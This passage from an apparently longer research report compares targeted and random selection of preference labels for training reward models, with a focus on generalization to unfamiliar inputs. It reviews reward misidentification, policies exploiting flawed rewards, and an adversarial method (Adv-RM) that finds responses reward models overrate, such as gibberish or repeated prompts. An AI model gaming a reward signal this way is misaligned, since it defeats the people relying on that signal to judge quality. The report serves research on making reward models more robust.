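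New inputs don't always have to cover the whole unfamiliar region. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed throughout the rightmost fifth of CoinRun levels learned to collect coins anywhere. But in one of the mazes Langosco and colleagues tested, the agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

#### Flagging them

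If every ensemble member has learned to reward length, selecting pairs by disagreement does not favor the pairs that separate length from quality. It may even pick them less often than random selection does, because it picks pairs where the members disagree about something else. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would still include about 20 of them.

Tamkin and colleagues' selection rule found the right examples, picking birds over the wrong background far more often than random selection would. But selecting by uncertainty helped only with pretrained networks. With networks trained from scratch, it did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse. The pretrained networks' internal features distinguished birds and backgrounds much more clearly, which may be why their uncertainty was more useful.

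A powerful search can also do harm when the signal guiding it is poor. In another maze environment, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated the best possible score from the mouse's highest score so far, which was a poor guide in the rare mazes with few chests. With this estimate, the method that edited mazes did worse than random training. It did much better when they calculated the best possible score exactly.

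#### Answering them correctly

A reward model gets weaker evidence that quality matters more than length from 200 targeted pairs that people label with 60% accuracy than from 20 ordinary pairs that separate the two and that people label with 90% accuracy. If people tend to choose long wrong answers because they sound convincing, they will label most of the targeted pairs incorrectly, and targeting would teach the reward model to prefer length faster than random labeling would.

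Zhou and Biyik found that none of the methods they tested on crowdsourced labels did better with actively selected comparisons than with random ones, perhaps because the annotators' preferences conflicted. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the reward signal is reliable in the distinguishing situations, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases.

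### An experiment that could decide

A team could test the two views by training an ensemble on 1,000 random comparisons, adding human labels in four different ways, and training a separate reward model for each.

| Arm | New labels | How the team picks the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | at random from the ordinary pool |
| Random unfamiliar | 1,000 | at random from newly produced unfamiliar inputs |
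| Disagreement | 1,000 | by ensemble disagreement, from the same unfamiliar inputs |
| Large random | 20,000 | at random from the ordinary pool |

The random unfamiliar arm shows how much of any gain comes from the new inputs alone. The large random arm has 20,000 labels, twice the number that would match a selection rule in the 2% example. Also training on just its first 3,000 and first 10,000 labels would show whether accuracy is still rising, with no extra labeling. Including the initial 1,000, the experiment needs 24,000 labels, or about 400 hours of work at a minute each. A team that can collect another 1,000 should use them to label pairs chosen by disagreement from the ordinary pool, which tests whether the rule finds the rare separating pairs there.

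It helps to know in advance which pairs separate the shortcut from quality. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) plants irrelevant features in training data, such as a random year that appears mostly in correct answers. It uses ratios of 10% and 90% and tests the models on data outside the training distribution. A team could similarly add a year to the better answer in 98% of pairs and to the worse answer in 2%, then count how many of the 2% each selection rule picks. It could repeat the experiment with the 2% share reduced to zero.

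The team could also use planted features to test whether the number or the share of separating pairs matters. They could train one reward model on 200 separating pairs and 800 ordinary ones, and another on the same 200 plus 9,800 ordinary ones. If the second model relies much more on the year, the share matters, and labeling more random pairs will not match targeting. The team should still test natural shortcuts, since a padded answer may mislead annotators in a way that a stray year does not.

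#### What to measure

The main measure is accuracy on human-labeled comparisons that the team fixes before any training. Half could come from ordinary use and half from unfamiliar sources. The unfamiliar sources should differ from those of the training candidates, or a reward model could do well by learning the quirks of one generator. Several people should label each test comparison, with enough time to check facts.

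A separate test should measure sensitivity to the shortcut. *One Bias After Another* does this for length. For each grade-school math problem, the researchers generated a correct answer averaging 171 words, a padded version of it averaging 477, and an incorrect answer averaging 184. They measured how often a reward model preferred each correct version to the incorrect one. A model with no length bias should do equally well with both. An older reward model did much better with the padded version, but several newer ones did worse with it, probably because their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. Targeted labels could cause the same reversal if the shorter answer is nearly always the right one, so the team should record the direction of the gap as well as its size.

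Evaluations should measure other shortcuts besides length. Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with a penalty on long answers, using four random seeds at each penalty strength. The answers became shorter but more overconfident, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a multiple-choice test alone would not have revealed these problems.

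The last measure is true quality after policy training. The team would train the same policy against each reward model with the same settings, then ask people to compare the answers without knowing which arm produced them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed dataset can't always distinguish removing a bias from moving it to another feature, even if the true reward is known. Evaluating the trained policy's outputs while tracking several features can distinguish the two. They recommend using at least two starting policies.

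Length can also bias these final judgments. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) adjusts for this by adding a term for relative length to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the policies. A team should report the scores with and without the adjustment, because some longer answers are better.

#### How to read the results

These invented accuracies on the unfamiliar test comparisons show how the results could look:

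| Random | Random unfamiliar | Disagreement | Large random | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 72% | 73% | label savings |
| 60% | 66% | 76% | 62% | better generalization, partly from the disagreement signal |
| 60% | 75% | 75% | 62% | better generalization from the new inputs alone |
| 60% | 70% | 61% | 62% | a signal that misses the separating pairs |
| 60% | 53% | 50% | 61% | people answering the unfamiliar pairs wrongly |

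The last pattern would appear only if the people who label the test set answer more reliably than those who label the training data. If both groups make the same mistake, the reward model will seem to improve.

No finite experiment can show that random labeling would never catch up. Accuracies of 60%, 61% and 62% at 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 random labels would make catching up unlikely at any affordable budget, but if accuracy were still climbing steeply, random labeling might catch up with more labels. The other measures should support the same conclusion. If accuracy on unfamiliar inputs rises and the length gap shrinks, but people don't prefer the trained policy's answers, the policy may be exploiting a different shortcut.

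### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to test on comparisons chosen by the same rule as the training data, which can overstate the benefit of targeting. Suppose targeting raises accuracy on separating pairs by 50 percentage points and changes nothing else. If these pairs make up 20% of a test set chosen by disagreement but 2% of ordinary use, accuracy rises by 10 points on the test set and only 1 point in ordinary use. A test set chosen by disagreement also leaves out errors that all the ensemble members share, which are the main weakness of targeting by disagreement. Testing only on ordinary comparisons can instead hide the benefit, because a reward model that scores only length would get 98% of them right in this example.

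With too few training runs, any pattern in the table may be due to chance. In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained some policies on pairs from high-disagreement prompts and others on the same number of pairs from random prompts. The high-disagreement policies scored higher with all three random seeds, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, but the 95% confidence interval for the average difference ran from −0.023 to 0.069. They concluded that the pilot neither established a benefit nor ruled out an important one. With three seeds, the exact test they used can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, and getting below 0.05 takes at least six seeds. Testing each policy on more prompts doesn't replace extra seeds, because all of that policy's results still come from one training run.

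A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two arms are equal. To claim that randomly chosen queries have caught up with targeted ones, the team should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin.

The pilot could not test whether human answers correct shared errors, because the ensemble's average score supplied the labels in both arms. Afrin and Shihab also describe controls they have not yet run, such as random prompts matched to the disagreement arm's prompts for length or initial score. If disagreement beats ordinary random selection but not length-matched random selection, length explains the gain.

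## What experiments on unfamiliar inputs have found

Nobody seems to have run the full experiment on preference comparisons, with targeted labels, random labels from both sources, and a much larger random set. The closest evidence comes from studies that fitted a reward model to one kind of input and tested it on another.

### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues used three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They trained an expert on each task's true reward and mixed random actions into its behavior to get attempts of varying quality. They used the true reward to label every comparison between two attempts, so the labels contained no mistakes. They then fitted a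 reward model to the labels and trained a new policy on the model's scores.

With the largest dataset, the reward models got 93% to 98% of held-out comparisons right, but the policies often failed. The table shows how often they succeeded, averaged over three runs:

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
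| Feeding | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97% |

Policy training was not at fault, because the reward models gave these policies higher scores than the ones trained on the true reward.

In nearly every recorded attempt at the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the reward model learned to give higher reward for a lower signed difference between their positions, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. Both rules fit the recorded attempts, and the policy learned to move the spoon toward the patient's head and even behind it. A comparison that included a spoon behind the head would have distinguished the two rules.

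More comparisons of the same kind helped a lot with feeding and hardly at all with the other two tasks. The number of comparisons also grew much faster than the number of attempts, because the researchers paired every attempt with every other. The largest dataset has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only eight times as many attempts (324 instead of 40).

Some of the failures had more to do with the reward model's inputs than with its labels. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. This didn't help in the feeding task because the misleading input also mattered to the task. The scratching policy kept failing with more data, a larger network, fewer irrelevant inputs and perfect labels. It improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully. Targeted labels might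 not have fixed that task either.

Tests on familiar data could also favor the worse reward model. EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations. By this measure, a larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data (0.21 versus 0.23), but farther from it on the situations that the trained policies reached (0.71 versus 0.60).

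The researchers also tried collecting comparisons from the current policy. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten attempts from the latest policy, compared them with the recorded attempts and with each other, and continued training the reward model and the policy. The reward model still did well on test comparisons, but the policy still performed poorly.

This result is discouraging for targeting, because the new comparisons came from the policy's own bad behavior and the labels were correct. A shortage of new data doesn't explain it, since with 324 recorded attempts at the start, each round would add 3,285 comparisons, and the new ones would outnumber the old by round 16, or sooner with the smaller datasets. Possible explanations include the short training in each round and the reward model's inputs. Tien and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it had no arm that selected comparisons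 by disagreement.

### Choosing queries when a cue is misleading

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested whether active selection prevents this kind of error. They built six small grid games with misleading cues, and in three of them the cue changes between training and testing. In one of these, the agent has to pick up a key. Most keys in training are yellow and most other objects are not, but in testing any object can be any color. The goal matches the misleading cue in 90% of the training layouts, so about 10% could be used to tell the cue from the goal.

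The IMPEC method keeps a ranked list of the behaviors that people have judged. It picks the new behavior whose place in the list should reveal the most about the reward model's weights, then asks people to compare it with ranked behaviors until it finds that place. With 31 behaviors already ranked, five comparisons are enough to place the new one, which implies a preference between it and each of the 31.

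The researchers gave each method the same number of comparisons and ran it five times. The scores for the three shifted games are average returns under the true reward:

| Game | No active selection | Information gain on single pairs | Volume removal | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal that moves | 3.51 | 3.60 | 4.66 | 7.21 |
| Go to the right door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Pick up a key | 10.60 | 9.93 | 10.80 | 11.52 |

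Volume removal is an older rule that picks the comparison expected to rule out the most reward functions. Neither volume removal nor ordinary information gain was reliably better than no active selection. IMPEC did clearly better in the first game, but Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence for its advantage as not particularly strong. The main difference was how often the reward model learned the misleading cue, which it did fairly often with every method except IMPEC.

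IMPEC chooses queries differently from ordinary information gain and also gets many more training labels from each answer, so the extra labels could account for much of its advantage. They also make mistakes more harmful, since one wrong answer can rank a behavior wrongly and produce many wrong labels. The researchers kept the noise in the answers low and acknowledge that IMPEC may be sensitive to it.

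### Asking where the policy and the reward model conflict

Disagreement between reward models doesn't reveal errors they share, but the policy provides another check. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward model's scores with the probabilities that the initial policy gives to the same responses. It argues that a strong conflict often means neither model has learned enough about the case. The method is called selective human-in-the-loop feedback via conflict-aware sampling (SHF-CAS).

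It uses two conflict scores, both computed on eight sampled responses per prompt. The first, PACS, applies to a single response:

PACS = |(r − mean of r)/(spread of r) − (ℓ − mean of ℓ)/(spread of ℓ)|

Here r is the response's reward, ℓ is its log-probability under the policy, and each spread is a standard deviation over the prompt's responses. Dividing by the spread puts rewards and log-probabilities on the same scale.

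The second score compares two rankings of the responses, one by reward and one by probability. If C pairs of responses are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, the score for N responses is

(C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2)

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues call this the Kendall-Tau distance, but a high value means agreement. It is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

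Suppose four responses have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the policy's log-probabilities are evenly spaced in the opposite order. The ranking score is −1, and the PACS values are 2.68, 0.89, 0.89 and 2.68, which average 1.79. If the log-probabilities were evenly spaced in the same order as the rewards, the ranking score would be 1 and every PACS value would be 0.

The method keeps a prompt if its ranking score is below one threshold and its average PACS is above another. It collects feedback on all the prompt's responses, fine-tunes the reward model on that feedback, and trains the policy on the new reward model. The average PACS cannot exceed 2. At the strictest PACS threshold in the main results, 1.6, a prompt qualifies only if the correlation between its rewards and log-probabilities is below about −0.28.

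Conflict between the policy and the reward model could reveal a length bias that a whole ensemble shares. Every extra token lowers a response's log-probability under the policy, so a reward model that favors long answers will tend to conflict with it. But the same conflict would appear if the longer answers were better. The method also misses any error that the policy and the reward model share. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues accept this because they assume the initial policy is strong and generally trustworthy.

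#### The two tasks and who gave the feedback

The safety task used a dataset of comparisons covering 19 categories of harm. The researchers trained the initial policy on seven categories and a smaller reward model on eight, with one category in common, so several categories were new to both. One prompt, from a category neither model had seen, asked how to conceal the dumping of toxic chemicals. The policy gave a harmful answer a low probability but the reward model gave it a high score, and the method flagged the conflict.

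In the helpfulness task, both models trained on samples of the same dataset of ordinary requests, so it does not test unfamiliar inputs in the same sense. The samples had few prompts in common.

No people answered the queries, despite the method's name. The feedback came either from a larger reward model or from GPT-4o, a language model by OpenAI. The larger reward model also scored the final policies. These are the results at the strictest threshold for each task:

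| Task | Feedback from | No new feedback | Random pairs | High-conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (lower is better) | reward model | 3.92 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Safety | GPT-4o | 3.92 | −1.46 | −3.53 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | reward model | −2.32 | 1.03 | 3.36 |
| Helpfulness | GPT-4o | −2.32 | 1.06 | 3.31 |

High-conflict pairs did better than the same number of random pairs every time, including when GPT-4o gave the feedback and a different model did the scoring. But the table has no error bars, and its scores are averages over the whole test set, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the categories that were new to both models.

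Liu, Khajavi and colleagues found that stricter thresholds gave better policies with fewer labels, which they take as evidence that the method finds the most important pairs. However, random selection improved in the same way. On the safety task with feedback from the reward model, random selection's score improved from 2.27 at a threshold of 1.4 to −0.64 at 1.6, even though it had fewer labels at 1.6. Adding correct labels should not make a policy worse, so something else must have affected the scores, perhaps the amount of fine-tuning.

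In these results, random selection at the 1.4 threshold happened to have more labels than high-conflict selection at 1.6, yet it scored much worse (2.27 versus −2.90). This would be good evidence that high-conflict selection generalizes better if random selection had improved with more labels, but it did not.

### Training an adversary to find the errors

A search can find much larger disagreements than a team would get by sampling from the policy. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a second policy to write responses that one reward model overrates. They call the method Adv-RM. The adversary gets a high reward if the target reward model scores its response above the average for the initial policy and another reward model scores it very low:

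adversary's reward = target's score − λ × other model's score

The weight λ is between 8 and 12 in their experiments. It matters because two reward models can disagree about a good response. If the models score one response at 2.5 and 1, and another at 0.5 and −1, the gap is 1.5 both times. But with λ = 10, the adversary earns −7.5 for the first response and 10.5 for the other, which the second model scores as bad.

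#### What it shows about disagreement

Bukharin and colleagues first tested two reward models that differed only in the order of their training data. A larger reward model supplied the training labels and the measure of true quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the initial policy and −0.70 on the adversary's responses. The target gave similar scores to both sets, so on the adversary's responses it tended to overrate quality more when disagreement was higher.

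Even under a strict definition of success, which required the response to be among roughly the worst 5% by true quality, 93% of the adversary's attacks worked. Only 16% worked when the two reward models had equal weights, so that the adversary maximized the simple difference between their scores. Large disagreement was therefore useful for detecting errors only when combined with an assumption about which model was wrong.

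The method also worked on three leading public reward models. Human judges, who didn't know which method had produced a response, compared the adversary's response with an ordinary one. They found the adversary's worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases for the three models. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, one to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and one to responses without punctuation.

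Attacks on one reward model rarely fooled the others. This suggests that separately developed reward models have different weaknesses, but the result is partly due to the search, which looks for responses that a second model scores low. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss responses that every reward model overrates.

#### Labels without a human answer

The researchers paired each successful attack with a response from the initial policy that had scored above average, and marked the attack as worse without asking people to label the pair. Two rounds of adding about 1,000 such pairs and retraining from scratch were enough to stop the attacks from working. Using more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety among the attacks.

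According to automated judges, policies trained against the new reward model kept improving on the initial policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional one. In the simulated setting, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher. The new reward model's accuracy on RewardBench was 84.0%, up from 83.3%, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown almost none of the benefit.

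The closest baseline to random selection is RRM, an earlier method that adds preference pairs containing random responses from other prompts. RRM was a strong baseline even though its extra responses were not chosen to expose errors, but Adv-RM's training was much more stable. Adv-RM's advantage didn't come from having more pairs, since RRM added two to five times as many pairs as the original dataset contained.

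These experiments do not test human labels on targeted pairs. Automatically labeling the attack as the worse response is safe only if it nearly always is worse, as with gibberish. In up to 21% of cases for the public reward models, human judges did not confirm that the attack was worse. A wrong label would teach the reward model to penalize a good response of an unfamiliar type. Automatic labeling also doesn't help when the right answer is in doubt, as with a new style of explanation that some people might prefer.

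Skipping human labels saves little money in Adv-RM. Two rounds added 448 GPU-hours to the 224 that conventional training takes, an extra cost of about $900 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for AERO. Having people label 1,000 pairs, at a minute each and $15 an hour, would cost about $250, so a team that has already paid for the search could afford to check its results with human labels.

### Recent studies mostly test on familiar inputs

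Few studies published in 2026 compare targeted labels with random ones on test inputs that differ from the training data, and none of those found for this report used human preference comparisons. Zhao and Jun averaged 50 runs on a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, and their method consistently beat the other selection rules. But they split the data at random into training and test sets, so the test comparisons resembled the training ones. Zhou and Biyik similarly evaluated their reward models on held-out answers from the tasks used in training.

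*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a two-stage rule for DPO at matched label budgets. The rule selects prompts on which the policy is uncertain, then filters the pairs by the gap between their rewards. The general finding is that random selection is hard to beat. The candidates came from the current policy, so even random selection gave training data close to what the policy produces. The experiment is therefore poorly suited to detecting gains on unfamiliar inputs.

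*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) studies shifted data directly, but for classifiers. According to the paper, using a classifier's uncertainty to choose which examples to label can reinforce a simple feature that happens to predict the right answer. Tamkin and colleagues found the opposite, but only with pretrained networks.

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) uses targeted comparisons only for testing. It draws prompts from a broad pool, collects responses from many language models, and sends a judge only the pairs that best distinguish the reward models. This reduces the number of labels needed to test the models on shifted inputs, but it doesn't reveal errors that the reward models share.

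### How the studies meet the three conditions

The table applies the three conditions for better generalization (separating inputs, a signal that flags them, and correct answers) to the studies above and to the earlier ones that tested on unfamiliar inputs. The last column shows whether random selection got many more labels than targeted selection.

| Study | Unfamiliar test | Separating inputs | Did the signal beat random choice? | Who answered | Larger random set |
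|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tien and colleagues | situations the new policy reaches | probably, from the current policy | no selection by signal | the true reward | yes, but no targeted arm |
| Chen and colleagues | new positions and colors | about 10% of layouts | only IMPEC, weakly | answers with little noise | no |
| Liu, Khajavi and colleagues | new categories of harm | yes | yes | a reward model or GPT-4o | by accident |
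| Bukharin and colleagues | later outputs of the policy | yes, from the adversary | yes, against RRM | nobody, labels assumed | RRM only |
| Mindermann and colleagues | 100 new environments | yes, for features present in training | yes | a simulated designer | no |
| Reddy and colleagues | new starting states | yes, constructed | yes, in label efficiency | simulated users | no |
| Gleave and Irving | news summaries | unknown, fixed pool | no | people | yes, the full dataset |
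| Melo and colleagues | news summaries | unknown, fixed pool | yes | people | yes |

The clearest gains came from experiments in which a program supplied the answers or the researchers assumed them. They show that targeting can work if the third condition holds, but not whether it holds with people. ReQueST's gain also depended on its access to places that the baselines couldn't reach, so the first condition explains more of it than the second does.

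Only the two summary studies had people answer the queries, and the news summaries were not much harder for the reward models than the Reddit ones. Gleave and Irving's medium-sized reward model, trained on all the Reddit comparisons, agreed with people on 61.4% of the news comparisons and 61.8% of the Reddit ones. A larger model agreed with people slightly more often on news (65.9%) than on Reddit (64.8%). If accuracy did not drop on news articles, targeted labels had no misgeneralization to correct, and a failure to beat random selection there is weak evidence about harder shifts.

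Melo and colleagues did beat random selection on the same news comparisons, with 68% fewer labels. Random selection reached the same quality when given more labels, which suggests that their method saves labels rather than improving generalization. We would also expect this result if the Reddit pool already contained the kinds of comparison that matter for news.

The large datasets in the study by Tien and colleagues show why the missing random arms matter. With 780 comparisons, ordinary labeling did very poorly on both the feeding and the scratching task. With 52,326, it did much better on feeding but not on scratching, a difference that a small random arm would not have revealed. In most of the other experiments a program gave the answers, so running random selection with ten times as many labels would have required only computing time.
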